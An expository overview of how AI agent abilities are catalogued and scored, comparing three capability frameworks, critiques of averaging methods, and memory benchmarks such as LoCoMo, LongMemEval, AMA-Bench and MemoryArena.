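# Memory, exploration, creative insight and robust reasoning in AI agents, and how each is measured

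## Lists of abilities and how they are scored

An AI agent is a model (a trained neural network) that acts in steps towards a goal and sees the result of each action before it chooses the next. An agent that works towards one goal for days or months needs more than knowledge. The writer Steve Newman has drawn up a short list of four abilities for such an agent:

- **Long-term memory:** keeping information beyond the current session and using it later.
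- **Exploration:** acting in order to learn something about the surroundings, even at some immediate cost. The alternative, exploitation, means acting on what the agent already knows in order to gain reward.
- **Creative insight:** producing an idea that is new, correct or useful, and that explains or solves something.
- **Robust reasoning:** reasoning that stays correct across repeats, rewordings, long chains of steps and misleading input.

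Other researchers have started from the whole range of human thinking and asked how much of it an AI system covers, using lists of nine or ten abilities. Comparing the lists shows which of the four abilities other researchers already include, and how much an overall score depends on how it is calculated.

### Three longer lists

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult. Its ten domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities. Psychologists developed the theory over about a century using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. Three of the domains cover acquired knowledge: general knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing. Three more cover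 memory: working memory (holding information in mind while using it), long-term storage and long-term retrieval. The other four are on-the-spot reasoning, vision, hearing and speed. Each domain is worth 10 of the 100 points, divided among narrower abilities. Long-term storage, for instance, has 4 points for linking unrelated things (a face to a name, a user to her preferences), 3 for remembering the gist of a story or an event, and 3 for recalling something exactly.

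In March 2026, Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which lists ten faculties. It treats eight as building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and steering one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and suppressing a habit. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that each draw on several of the eight. The paper separates memory from learning, so a system that cannot update a fact it holds has failed at learning, while one that took in a fact and later lost it has failed at memory. It does not divide memory into short-term and long-term stores, on the grounds that those are mechanisms of the human brain.

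The last of the three comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises its member countries on policy. *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (OECD, 2025) describes nine scales of five levels each. Three cover seeing and acting in the physical world: vision, manipulation and robotic intelligence. The other six cover language; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; metacognition and critical thinking; and knowledge, learning and memory. The OECD left a draft scale for consciousness out of the first release.

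| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | Two domains of ten, storage and retrieval | A faculty of its own, with learning beside it | One scale for knowledge, learning and memory together |
| Exploration | No entry; the nearest is "adaptation", 1 point in 100 | No entry; the nearest are learning from reward and choosing a learning strategy | Level 4 of the knowledge, learning and memory scale |
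| Creative insight | Fluency of ideas, inside memory retrieval | No faculty; parts of it sit under cognitive flexibility and knowledge discovery | A scale of its own |
| Robust reasoning | On-the-spot reasoning | Reasoning, and partly problem solving | Problem solving, and partly critical thinking |
| Main additions | Working memory, vision, hearing, speed | Attention, metacognition, executive functions, social cognition | Social interaction, metacognition, vision, robotics |

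Of the four abilities, exploration is covered least. The "adaptation" point rests on tasks like the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person has to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards by being told "right" or "wrong". This involves trying things in order to learn, but one point in a hundred is very little for an ability an agent needs in any unfamiliar setting. Only the OECD names exploration, and it places it high on its scale. A level 4 system identifies gaps in its knowledge and balances exploration against exploitation. The OECD found only limited efforts of this kind, in constrained domains.

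The three groups disagree about creativity. Hendrycks and colleagues measure how readily a system produces ideas, with prompts such as listing uses for a pencil, which captures the quantity of ideas more than their quality. Burnell and colleagues considered including creativity as a separate faculty but decided against it. They argue that people usually call a product creative when it is both novel and good, but that judgements of "good" are subjective and differ by field, and that novelty plus quality may just describe intelligent behaviour in general. The OECD has a creativity scale, but its criteria change partway up. Levels 1 to 3 judge the product, which must be valuable at level 1, also novel at level 2 and also surprising at level 3. Level 4 adds the process, and level 5 adds the system's own intentions. A system could presumably make first-rate discoveries and still miss level 5 because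 it did not choose its own goals.

Every list includes reasoning, but none has a separate entry for consistency. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions to catch systems that have trained on the test. Burnell and colleagues note that the same system can give wildly different results when it repeats a task, and they treat this as measurement noise. That variation matters a lot when judging an agent that has to get hundreds of steps right in a row.

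### Points, percentiles and levels

Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
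| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Of the 30 points gained between the two models, 10 come from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 could not score. Another 7 come from reasoning and 6 from mathematics. Both models scored zero on all three parts of storage. Their retrieval scores were also the same, with 4 of the 6 points for fluency and none of the 4 for avoiding hallucinations (confident false statements).

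Some of these cells need careful reading. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, a commentary by one of the paper's co-authors and a contributor to the publication AI Frontiers, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) attribute part of GPT-5's missing reasoning score to weak vision. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual pattern test, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given the same problems as text. If they are right, a point lost under "reasoning" may belong under "vision". They regard storage as the one gap that ordinary engineering probably won't close and that needs a breakthrough.

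Scoring is partly a matter of judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues provide task descriptions with examples rather than a fixed dataset, and expect that different graders may reach different totals. They argue that this lets graders use the best tests available at the time, whereas a fixed dataset tends to cover its target poorly. But outsiders cannot easily check a score, and the blog post *Continual Learning* criticises the paper for giving little detail on how each ability was scored. In August 2026 the project page still listed official scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the zero for storage describes a model from 2025. Khoja and Hiscott forecast a 50% chance of a score of 95 or more by the end of 2028. When Khoja reposted his essay containing that forecast, he added that later models had made him more confident in it, but he gave no domain scores.

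A percentage score also needs a definition of 100, and Burnell and colleagues propose defining the scale by comparison with people. Evaluators would test a system on many held-out tasks for each faculty, meaning unpublished tasks that the system cannot have trained on. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The system's score for each faculty would be the share of the sample that it beats. A system that scores below the median on even one of the ten faculties will probably struggle with some real work. This is still a plan, and the paper profiles only three hypothetical systems, because Burnell and colleagues judge the existing tests too patchy and too public to profile real ones.

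DeepMind ran a competition for better tests on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests. The Google blog post *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced $200,000 in prizes for new benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) in the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entries closed in April 2026, with results due on 1 June.

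One prizewinner in the executive functions track was Turn Bench, a set of small turn-based games that one of its two makers describes in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In the farm games, a player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that produces them, and the goal changes partway through. Anthropic's Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that could no longer be finished in time, wrote that this had been a critical mistake, and kept building. In the battle games, the player must work out which creature beats which. The model Qwen3-30B found its best match-up on the third turn, kept testing the others until about turn 13, and was then caught out when the game reversed the rules. Five human testers found the games trivial.

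These failures don't fit under any single named faculty. The second, for example, looks like a failure of memory, exploration and flexibility at once. Turn Bench's maker acknowledges that nothing yet connects its scores to performance in real jobs, and that the results may not hold with a different prompt.

The OECD has no common test. A separate group of experts wrote each scale and rated current systems on it, using whatever evidence was available in the field. For vision, the experts sampled 120 of more than 600 applications; for knowledge, learning and memory, they reasoned from how systems are built. They rated large language models at about level 3 for language and for knowledge, learning and memory, and ChatGPT at level 2 for social interaction. In problem solving, they rated large language models at level 3 for handling problems in everyday language, but closer to level 1 for the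 kinds of problem the models could reliably solve. The OECD finalised these ratings in November 2024, so they describe that year's models and are weak evidence about those of late 2026.

### How an average hides a zero

Suppose two systems are scored from 0 to 100 on ten domains. System A scores 72 on every domain, while System B scores 80 on nine and 0 on the tenth, say long-term memory storage. The arithmetic mean, which is the sum of the scores divided by ten, is 72 for both. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the scores, is 72 for A but 0 for B, because a single zero makes the product zero.

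Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, makes this the centre of a published criticism of the 57% figure. Adding up domains assumes that a strength in one place makes up for a hole in another, and Fourati argues that general intelligence does not work that way. The proposed replacement uses a family of means with an adjustable exponent p:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores. At p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which weak domains pull down even further. Fourati computes the result for every p from −1 to 1 and averages over that range. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. The 58% comes from an earlier total, one point above the 57% in the table.

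The direction of the criticism seems right, but the exact numbers are less trustworthy. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth of full marks, which gives System B a geometric mean of about 21. A floor of one thousandth would give 41, and one billionth would give 10. The same system's score therefore depends on the floor, and there is no experimental basis for choosing one.

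Fourati attributes the fall to minimal proficiency in several domains. That fits GPT-4, which scores zero in four domains, but GPT-5 scores zero only in storage. GPT-5's other nine domains have an arithmetic mean of 63% and a geometric mean of 58%, a difference of only five points. Fourati also notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a hard test of abstract puzzles, but one such similarity is weak evidence for a formula.

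The choice of mean also affects scores within a single domain. GPT-5 earned 7 of 10 points for on-the-spot reasoning and missed the single point for adaptation. When Fourati takes a weighted geometric mean of the parts, the reasoning score falls from 70% to 19%. Adaptation, the only item on the list that resembles exploration, therefore has little effect on the score when points are added but largely determines it under the geometric mean.

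Hendrycks and colleagues had already warned that a system could score 90% overall with zero for storage, and that it would then have a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting the score for each ability along with the total, which is probably the best answer available. Which mean is correct depends on how far one ability can substitute for another, and neither side has measured that. For example, an agent whose harness (the software around the model) keeps good notes may manage some jobs, for some length of time, with no storage in the model itself.

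### Rating the questions

Unlike these scores, which start from a system's answers, demand annotation starts from the test questions. Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, introduced 18 rubrics for judging what a test item requires of the test-taker. In *Scales++* (2025), a later work that uses the ratings to pick smaller test sets, the language model GPT-4o reads an item together with a rubric for one dimension, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. It then rates from 0 to 5 how much that dimension contributes to getting the item right. A chemistry calculation might rate 3 for natural science, 2 for quantitative reasoning and 0 for modelling other minds.

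An analyst can use the ratings to build a profile of a model's abilities. For logical reasoning, the analyst can group the items by how much of it they demand and measure how often the model succeeds at each level. If the model gets 95% right at level 1, 80% at level 2, 50% at level 3 and 15% at level 4, its logical reasoning is at about level 3, where it succeeds half the time. Doing the same for the other dimensions gives the full profile. A model may fail an item with easy logic because the chemistry is hard, so the analyst needs items on which the ability in question is the main obstacle.

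This has advantages over a plain percentage. Level 3 means the same thing on an old benchmark and a new one, so the scale can remain useful after a test is saturated, meaning that the best systems score too high for it to separate them. The ratings also show what a benchmark measures. For example, a "reasoning" test may mostly require knowledge. Since the profile and the ratings use the same units, they can be used to predict a model's result on an item that is new to it. The OECD built its metacognition scale this way. It rated the questions in three existing benchmarks for how much self-monitoring each required, then compared models' results with the ratings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came out at levels 2 to 3.

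*Scales++* names sixteen dimensions, including attention, critical thinking, calibration of what one knows, and five kinds of knowledge, but none of them covers a long-running agent's ability to store information across sessions, explore, or have a new idea. This may be because raters judge one item at a time. They can see from a question's text that it needs algebra, but the need to remember something from an earlier session arises over the course of a task and doesn't show in a single item.

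### Do human categories fit machines?

Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory summarises how test scores vary together among people. *Continual Learning* considers it a reasonable starting point but stresses that it does not explain why the abilities arise or how they interact. Language models have no childhood, no brain and a very different training history, so their abilities could cluster differently. The Turn Bench post, *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, adds the practical concern that decades of research connect people's scores on mental tests with their performance at work, but very little such research exists for language models.

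Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only example of general intelligence we have, and that a definition of human-level AI has to refer to humans somewhere. This is a fair defence of the list as a checklist of what an educated adult can do. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether the headings match real divisions within the machine.

Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some parts of human cognition will prove irrelevant to AI and that AI systems will have abilities people lack. They have already added one such ability, reading text directly as tokens instead of by sight. To avoid relying too much on the human model, they mainly ask what a system accomplishes, whatever mechanism it uses. They admit that nobody has yet shown how a weakness in each faculty affects performance on real tasks.

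Neither reply covers a stronger use of the categories, which is to predict performance on some tests from performance on others. When a person does well on a few reasoning tests, a psychologist can infer a good deal about how they would do on others, because people's scores on different tests are correlated. Fourati relies on the same human pattern to argue that a gap in one domain must hold back the others. Drawing such conclusions about machines requires evidence from machines, which could come from statistical studies of whether their abilities are correlated.

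The choice of categories affects how an agent's memory is scored. People have a working memory that holds a handful of items and a separate store that lasts for years. A model has a context window, the text it can read at one time, which may hold an entire codebase. Its harness may add files and a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call the use of long contexts in place of storage a "capability contortion", a workaround that uses a lot of computation and breaks down over days or weeks. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they grant that a history question no longer tests memory if the system has internet access. An agent that keeps notes in a file and rereads them every day could therefore score close to zero on Hendrycks and colleagues' list and respectably on Burnell and colleagues' list.

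## Memory: storing and recalling information

An agent can store information in four places: the model's weights, the context window, summaries of earlier text, and a store outside the model. Whether an agent that rereads its own notes has a memory depends on which of these count as memory.

### Where the information sits

Training puts information into the weights, the numbers inside the neural network. *Hippocampus* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of memory as opaque, expensive to update and tied to one model's internals. A developer would have to train the model again to store one user's new address in its weights.

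The context window holds text word for word, and its size is measured in tokens (words or parts of words). Its contents are lost when the session ends unless the harness saves them, and a long job will eventually fill the window.

When the context window fills, many harnesses have the model summarize the older text and continue from the summary. Each pass tends to drop details that came up only once. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, imagines an assistant that handles 50 exchanges a day and has condensed its history at least three times after a week. An instruction from the first day never to call the production database directly may survive the first pass but be lost by the third. Du says the example mirrors problems in deployed chatbots and coding assistants.

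The outside store can be a folder of files, a database or a vector index. A vector index turns each record into a list of numbers so that a search can find records with similar meaning. The store can grow almost without limit, and a person can correct its entries, but the model receives only the records that the search returns.

### One cycle, and where it breaks

Suppose a user asks for help with car insurance and mentions in passing that she bought the car last month. Weeks later she asks when its first service is due. To answer, the system has to get through four steps:

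1. Write. The harness cuts the conversation into pieces and saves them with a date, perhaps adding short facts that a model has extracted ("bought a car in March").
2. Manage. It compares the new record with older ones, merges duplicates and deals with contradictions.
3. Retrieve. It turns the later question into a search and copies the best matches into the context window.
4. Read. The model works out an answer from those matches.

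The purchase date can be lost at the first step if the system ignores remarks made in passing. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LongMemEval*, saw this in the chat assistant Coze, while ChatGPT tended to overwrite crucial information as the chat went on. With its memory feature, ChatGPT answered 58% of 97 questions about short chat histories. The same model, GPT-4o, answered 92% when it could read the whole history. Those products date from August 2024, but the design choice behind the overwriting remains. Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Agent Zero Memory*, compare how memory systems treat a fact that changes. Mem0 replaces or deletes the old value, Zep keeps it and marks it as no longer valid, and HippoRAG keeps both versions side by side. (Zhu and Wu develop a competing system.)

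A wrong answer alone doesn't show which step failed. *EvalMem* (2026) separately checks whether the needed fact is in the store, whether the system's search returned it, and whether the model can answer when given the right evidence. Across seven memory systems tested on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long chats, search faults affected 22.1% of all questions, storage faults 7.7% and answering faults 6.5%. A wrong answer can have more than one fault. The most common was a stored fact that the search didn't return, at 12.0%.

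Returning more records is only a partial remedy. In the *EvalMem* experiments, accuracy peaked at eight to ten records. Returning twenty records instead of ten recovered more of the missing facts but also raised the share of questions spoiled by irrelevant material from 5.5% to 12.5%.

Storage, rather than search, may sometimes be the weak step. A careless summary of a chat can still keep the main facts because people repeat themselves, but a log of an agent's actions contains little repetition. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on logs from a simulated grid world. The model answered 46% of questions correctly when given the relevant log entries in full, but 27% when given only what the system MemoryBank had stored from those entries. Relying on MemoryBank's own search lowered accuracy by just one more point. With HippoRAG2, search caused the larger loss, as accuracy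 fell from 46% to 37% after storage and to 21% after search.

### Tests of recall, from easy to hard

| Test | What the system reads | Questions | Top score | Saturated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planted sentence | Filler of any length | One per text | 96–99% at 32,000 tokens, by a very small model | Yes |
| LoCoMo | 10 chats of about 16,600 tokens each | 1,986, usually cut to 1,540 | 94.4% | Yes |
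| LongMemEval, short version | About 115,000 tokens per question | 500 | 95.6% | Nearly |
| LongMemEval, long version | About 1.5 million tokens per question | 500 | 72.0% | No |
| AMA-Bench | Agent logs averaging 57,000 tokens | 2,496 | 72.3% | No |
| LongMemEval-V2 | Agent logs totalling 25 or 115 million tokens | 451 | 72.5% | No |

In the simplest test, a model must find one sentence hidden in a long text, like a needle in a haystack. In the version used in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026), the sentence gives "the secret code of the river" as a four-digit number. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, very small by current standards, finds it almost every time in 32,000 tokens of neutral text, but an ordinary word search would also find it.

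Maharana, Lee and colleagues introduced LoCoMo in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2024). They gave pairs of language-model agents a personality and a timeline of life events, had them chat over many sessions, and asked people to correct the conversations. *AMA* (2026) counts 841 LoCoMo questions that need a single fact, 282 that combine several, 321 about time and 96 that need outside knowledge. The other 446 are trick questions that the system should refuse to answer. Most comparisons leave them out, and *ATANT v1.1* (2026) reports that 444 of them have an empty answer key.

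LoCoMo originally scored an answer by counting the words it shared with the answer key. *Synthius-Mem* (2026) gives the example of an answer that names a user's dog and two cats, which is correct and more detailed than the key but loses marks for the extra words. Most researchers now have a second language model, the judge, mark each answer right or wrong. *Synthius-Mem* reports 94.4% with this kind of scoring.

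That is probably higher than a perfect system should score. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) lists 99 errors in the 1,540 reference answers, or 6.4%, which would cap an accurate system at about 93.6%. One reference answer names a Ferrari model that appears nowhere in the conversation. The audit is a company's blog post, but *LazyMem* (2026) also reports wrong reference answers, for 19 of 314 questions. Penfield Labs also gave the judge deliberately wrong answers. The judge caught about 89% of wrong names and dates but accepted 63% of answers that had the right topic and none of the details. A difference of a point or two between leading systems on LoCoMo therefore means very little.

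LongMemEval scatters its evidence through chats between a user and an assistant, often in passing remarks. It tests five abilities: extracting a fact, reasoning across sessions, reasoning about time, using the latest version of a fact, and recognising when the chats don't contain the answer. Only 30 questions test the last ability. A judge model marks the answers, and in the original study it agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time. In 2024 GPT-4o scored 61% when it read the whole 115,000-token history and 87% when it read only the sessions with the evidence. By August 2026 Zhu and Wu had reached 95.6%, and their accuracy varied by only 3.4 points across eight models.

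High scores on the short version still depend on the set-up. In the same month, *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) reported 65.6% for its best memory system, using a cheaper model with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Reading the full history scored one point higher. Penfield Labs objects that the short version's 115,000 tokens fit inside most current context windows, so it tests how well a model uses its window more than whether it can remember. The objection seems right, but it doesn't apply to the long version. On that version, *Where to Look and What to Use* (2026) reports 54.2% for its best method, which uses a small model, and 12.2% for reading as much of the history as fits in 128,000 tokens. In 2024, Wu and colleagues had already reached 72.0% with the stronger GPT-4o by searching single exchanges, each indexed under both its text and the facts extracted from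 it.

Both tests measure memory of what people said. An agent also has to remember what it did, which AMA-Bench tests using logs from six kinds of work, including web browsing, programming and games. Its questions cover recalling a step, working out which action made another possible, tracking a changing state and summarizing a long stretch of events. GPT-5.2, a model from 2025, scored 72.3% when it read the logs directly.

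With the smaller model Qwen3-32B, reading the whole log scored 51.8%, the best existing memory system scored 46.1%, and the popular Mem0 scored only 21.0%. A new system by Zhao and colleagues, which records causes and effects and can run keyword searches, scored 57.2%. In two environments, the memory systems that answered better also helped an agent finish more tasks (correlations of 0.96 and 0.98), but that comparison covers only six systems and one model.

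*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses logs of web agents' actions on customised shopping, forum and office sites. The logs are far too long for any context window. An experienced colleague could answer the test questions, which are of five kinds: where things are on a page, what happens after an action, how to do a routine job, which pitfalls recur, and whether a question rests on a false assumption. Many answers appear only in logs of failed attempts. The memory system may pass at most 200,000 tokens to a fixed small model, which answers the question. Exact matching or a judge scores the answer, and the researchers also time the search.

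Without the logs, that small model gets about 1% right. The best method stores the logs as plain files and has a coding agent search them using a short guide, and it averages 72.5%. OpenAI's Codex scores 69.3% without the guide but takes about three minutes per question. The strongest standard search takes under a second and scores 48.5%. On pitfalls, even the best method scores under 50%. All of these tests end once the system answers, while MemoryArena and the Continual Learning Exam test whether memory improves later work.

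### Does accuracy fall as the text grows?

Context rot is a decline in accuracy as the text gets longer, even when the text still fits in the context window. The newest evidence suggests that the content of the added text matters more than its length.

When Liu replaced the neutral filler with sentences in the same form as the planted one, some of them giving the river a different code, the small model's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. The explanation lies in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the parts of its input. If the planted sentence gets a relevance score s and the other pieces of text get scores s₁, s₂ and so on, its share of attention is:

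share = eˢ / (eˢ + eˢ¹ + eˢ² + …)

If the planted sentence scores 10 and each of a thousand filler pieces scores 0, the sentence keeps about 96% of the attention. Adding one rival that also scores 10 reduces that share to about 49%. In Liu's trials on five models, the attention left on the planted sentence accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in how badly the model did, while text length accounted for 2% to 8%.

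One weakness of the experiment is that if a text gives two codes for the river and marks neither as current, even a perfect reader can only guess. Sentences with the same form about other subjects did little harm, at least in texts of about 2,000 tokens. The experiment is therefore good evidence that adding neutral text does little harm to simple lookup, but weaker evidence that models get confused by material a careful reader could sort out. It also covers only models of up to 3 billion parameters.

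*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result about length for a much stronger model, GPT-5.5, which attempted abstract puzzles with thousands of unrelated puzzles in its context window. Its accuracy was 44.2% at about 99,000 tokens and 42.0% at about 790,000, a difference small enough to be chance. The comparison starts at 99,000 tokens, so it would miss any loss that occurs at shorter lengths.

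Models seem to do worse on longer and messier tasks. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026), four flagship models doing long searches for information gave up or offered an uncertain wrong answer well before the context window was full, even on fairly easy questions. On AMA-Bench's artificial logs, accuracy dropped sharply beyond 32,000 tokens when models read the whole log. In *Locomo-Plus* (2026), models could still recall simple facts as chats grew longer, but they quickly lost track of implied constraints, such as that someone who adopted a dog months ago wants dog food when she asks about pet food.

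### An address that changes twice

In January a user tells her agent that she lives on Elm Street. In May she asks about parking permits on Harbour Road, "where I've just moved". In September she moves to Mill Lane and has the agent change the delivery address on a shopping site. In December she asks the agent some questions.

| What went wrong | What she sees | Test that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
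| The system never stored the September move | It says she lives on Harbour Road | LongMemEval, updated facts |
| A summary kept only "has moved twice" | It can't name any street | LoCoMo, single facts; LongMemEval, extraction |
| The search missed one of three stored addresses | It lists two streets when she asks for all of them | LongMemEval, reasoning across sessions |
| The search found all three and the model chose an old one | It says she lives on Harbour Road | LongMemEval, updated facts |
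| Each new address overwrote the last | It can't say where she lived in June | LongMemEval, time |
| She never gave her landlord's name | It makes one up | LongMemEval, absent answers |
| The shopping site rejected the change | It says the address is up to date | AMA-Bench, tracking state |

The planted-sentence test would not catch any of the problems with changing addresses, because it contains only one address. Two different failures also lead to the same wrong answer, Harbour Road, and only inspecting the memory store, as *EvalMem* does, can distinguish them. To fix these failures, the first system has to record more, and the second has to date its records and prefer the latest.

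Newer tests concentrate on outdated facts. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) checks that an answer avoids memories that are no longer valid, and *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* follows changing facts through conversations of up to about 600 turns. Questions are probably harder when a fact returns to an earlier value, as it would if the user had moved back to Elm Street in September. On a test of changing facts that accompanies *EvalMem*, seven memory systems averaged 60.8% accuracy overall but only 47.3% on such cases.

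## Memory: using earlier work to do later work

Using memory can require noticing, without being asked, that an old fact matters to a new plan. For example, a woman's cable box dies, and a technician can come the next afternoon. While planning for the visit, she remembers that the last technician who came at that time of day had trouble parking, so she asks her husband to take the car to work. Newman, who drew up the short list of four abilities, uses a version of this example in *Why We Won't Achieve AGI Until Memory Is A Core Architectural Component*.

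A recall test removes that difficulty because the question specifies what to look for. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey that also proposes a way of testing memory, describes four gates that a past experience must pass. The system must preserve the experience, be able to reach it, use it, and do better as a result. Recall tests such as LoCoMo mostly examine the first two gates. Several tests from 2026 examine the last two by giving an agent work that depends on its earlier work.

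### A toner that suits the cleanser

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced a benchmark called MemoryArena in *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks*. In its shopping tasks, an agent buys six products in a fixed order and within a total budget, with a separate session for each purchase. In one task, the agent buys a gel facial cleanser in the first session and has to buy a toner in the next. The instructions specify that a gel must be paired with an astringent toner, not a milky or rose one, and that a cream goes with rose, but they don't include which cleanser the agent bought.

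Each later session offers five products, three of which are compatible with the earlier purchases. A preference such as "highest rated" then determines which of the three is correct. An agent that has lost track of the gel can't apply the rules, even if it reads them all correctly.

In one pair of logs, the agent had bought a television and a compact soundbar and now needed a wall mount. The compatibility rules required an articulating mount for a compact soundbar and ruled out a low-profile one. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with its whole history in the context window, bought an articulating mount. When the same model used keyword search over its history instead, it retrieved the rules but not the record of the soundbar, and it bought a low-profile mount that suited the television but not the soundbar.

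MemoryArena has 701 tasks with an average of 6.9 linked subtasks, and a task takes 57 actions on average.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Subtasks in each | What later subtasks depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 150 | 6 | Features of earlier purchases |
| Group travel | 270 | 5–9 | Plans already made for other travellers |
| Web search | 221 | 2–16 | Conditions and findings from earlier searches |
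| Mathematics | 40 | 2–16 | Results proved earlier in the same argument |
| Physics | 20 | 2–12 | Results derived earlier in the same argument |

In the group travel tasks, one person's itinerary is already settled and others join one at a time. A newcomer might ask to have dinner with another traveler on the second day, or want a hotel rated at least two levels above that traveler's. Each newcomer's plan has about 30 slots to fill. The mathematics and physics tasks come from research papers, which specialists split into chains of intermediate results.

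### Success, progress and the kind of memory

He et al. report two main scores. The progress score is the share of subtasks that the agent gets right, averaged over tasks. The success rate is the share of whole tasks that it completes. An agent that buys five of six products correctly has a progress score of 83% on that task but hasn't completed it. In web search, mathematics and physics, success depends only on the last question, so an agent can still succeed after earlier mistakes.

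The researchers compared three ways of carrying information between sessions. With plain history, the harness pastes the record of earlier sessions into the context window. A retrieval system stores the record and fetches the parts that match the current subtask. A memory system also extracts, condenses or reorganizes what it stores. The table gives GPT-5-mini's success rate with each.

| Memory (%) | Shopping | Travel | Search | Maths | Physics | Average |
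|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain history | 1 | 0 | 6 | 21 | 50 | 16 |
| Memory system: Letta | 0 | 0 | 16 | 11 | 45 | 14 |
| Memory system: Mem0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 18 | 25 | 13 |
| Memory system: Mirix | 0 | 0 | 10 | 18 | 35 | 13 |
| Memory system: Mem0 with a graph | 0 | 0 | 15 | 19 | 25 | 12 |
| Memory system: ReasoningBank | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 | 35 | 12 |
| Retrieval: keywords | 0 | 0 | 28 | 18 | 40 | 17 |
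| Retrieval: similar meaning | 0 | 0 | 23 | 25 | 50 | 20 |
| Retrieval: MemoRAG | 0 | 0 | 22 | 24 | 40 | 17 |
| Retrieval: GraphRAG | 0 | 0 | 4 | 23 | 60 | 17 |

Three other models with plain history averaged 9% (GPT-4.1-mini), 16% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 19% (Gemini 3 Flash). The averages range from 9% to 20%, even though memory systems score nearly full marks on LoCoMo. All five memory systems did slightly worse than plain history with the same model, and the four retrieval systems did slightly better.

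Those differences are small and depend on how the average is taken. The average gives the 20 physics tasks as much weight as the 270 travel tasks, so two physics problems move a system's average by two points. If every task counts equally, plain history falls to about 5%, while Mem0, MemoRAG and the two simple searches reach 9% to 11%. Nearly all of that lead comes from web search, where the logs can exceed 120,000 tokens and a model with plain history does poorly. In shopping, where the history is much shorter, plain history had a progress score of 58%, against 27% to 56% for the rest. Outside memory seems to help when the history is too long for the model to read well and to lower performance when it isn't. It also takes longer. GPT-5-mini needed 74 seconds per subtask with plain history and between 90 and 133 with the other methods.

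He et al. suggest two reasons for the weak results. First, a memory store returns fragments, often shortened or out of order, whereas plain history gives the model a continuous record. Second, the model was not trained together with the store, so it may send the wrong queries or make poor use of what the store returns.

The appendix repeats part of the comparison with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Averaged in the same way, its success rate was 19% with plain history, 16% with Letta, 11% with the graph version of Mem0, 23% with MemoRAG and 26% with a search for similar meaning. Its success rate on group travel stayed at zero with all five, meaning that it never got the plans for a whole group right. The zero makes the model look much worse than it was, because with plain history it still met 89% of the individual travel constraints and got 20% of the travellers' plans entirely right.

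### How much of the failure is forgetting?

Agents can fail MemoryArena tasks for reasons other than poor memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with plain history made 79% of its purchases correctly but completed 12% of the shopping tasks. If each of six purchases independently had a 79% chance of being correct, all six would be correct only 24% of the time, so much of the gap comes from requiring every purchase in a task to be correct. Some mistakes are also unrelated to earlier purchases. In one log, GPT-5-mini was looking for the cheapest suitable moisturizer but bought the first one it opened, for $19.99, without checking the others, although a suitable one cost $13.45.

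He et al. tried to measure how much a better memory would improve results. They gave the model the correct results of all earlier subtasks and short summaries of how to do the work, which is about as close to a perfect memory as they could get. Success rose by 1.6 points in shopping (from 1%), 5 in travel (from 0%), 5 in web search (from 6%) and 16 in mathematics (from 26%), so most tasks remained unsolved.

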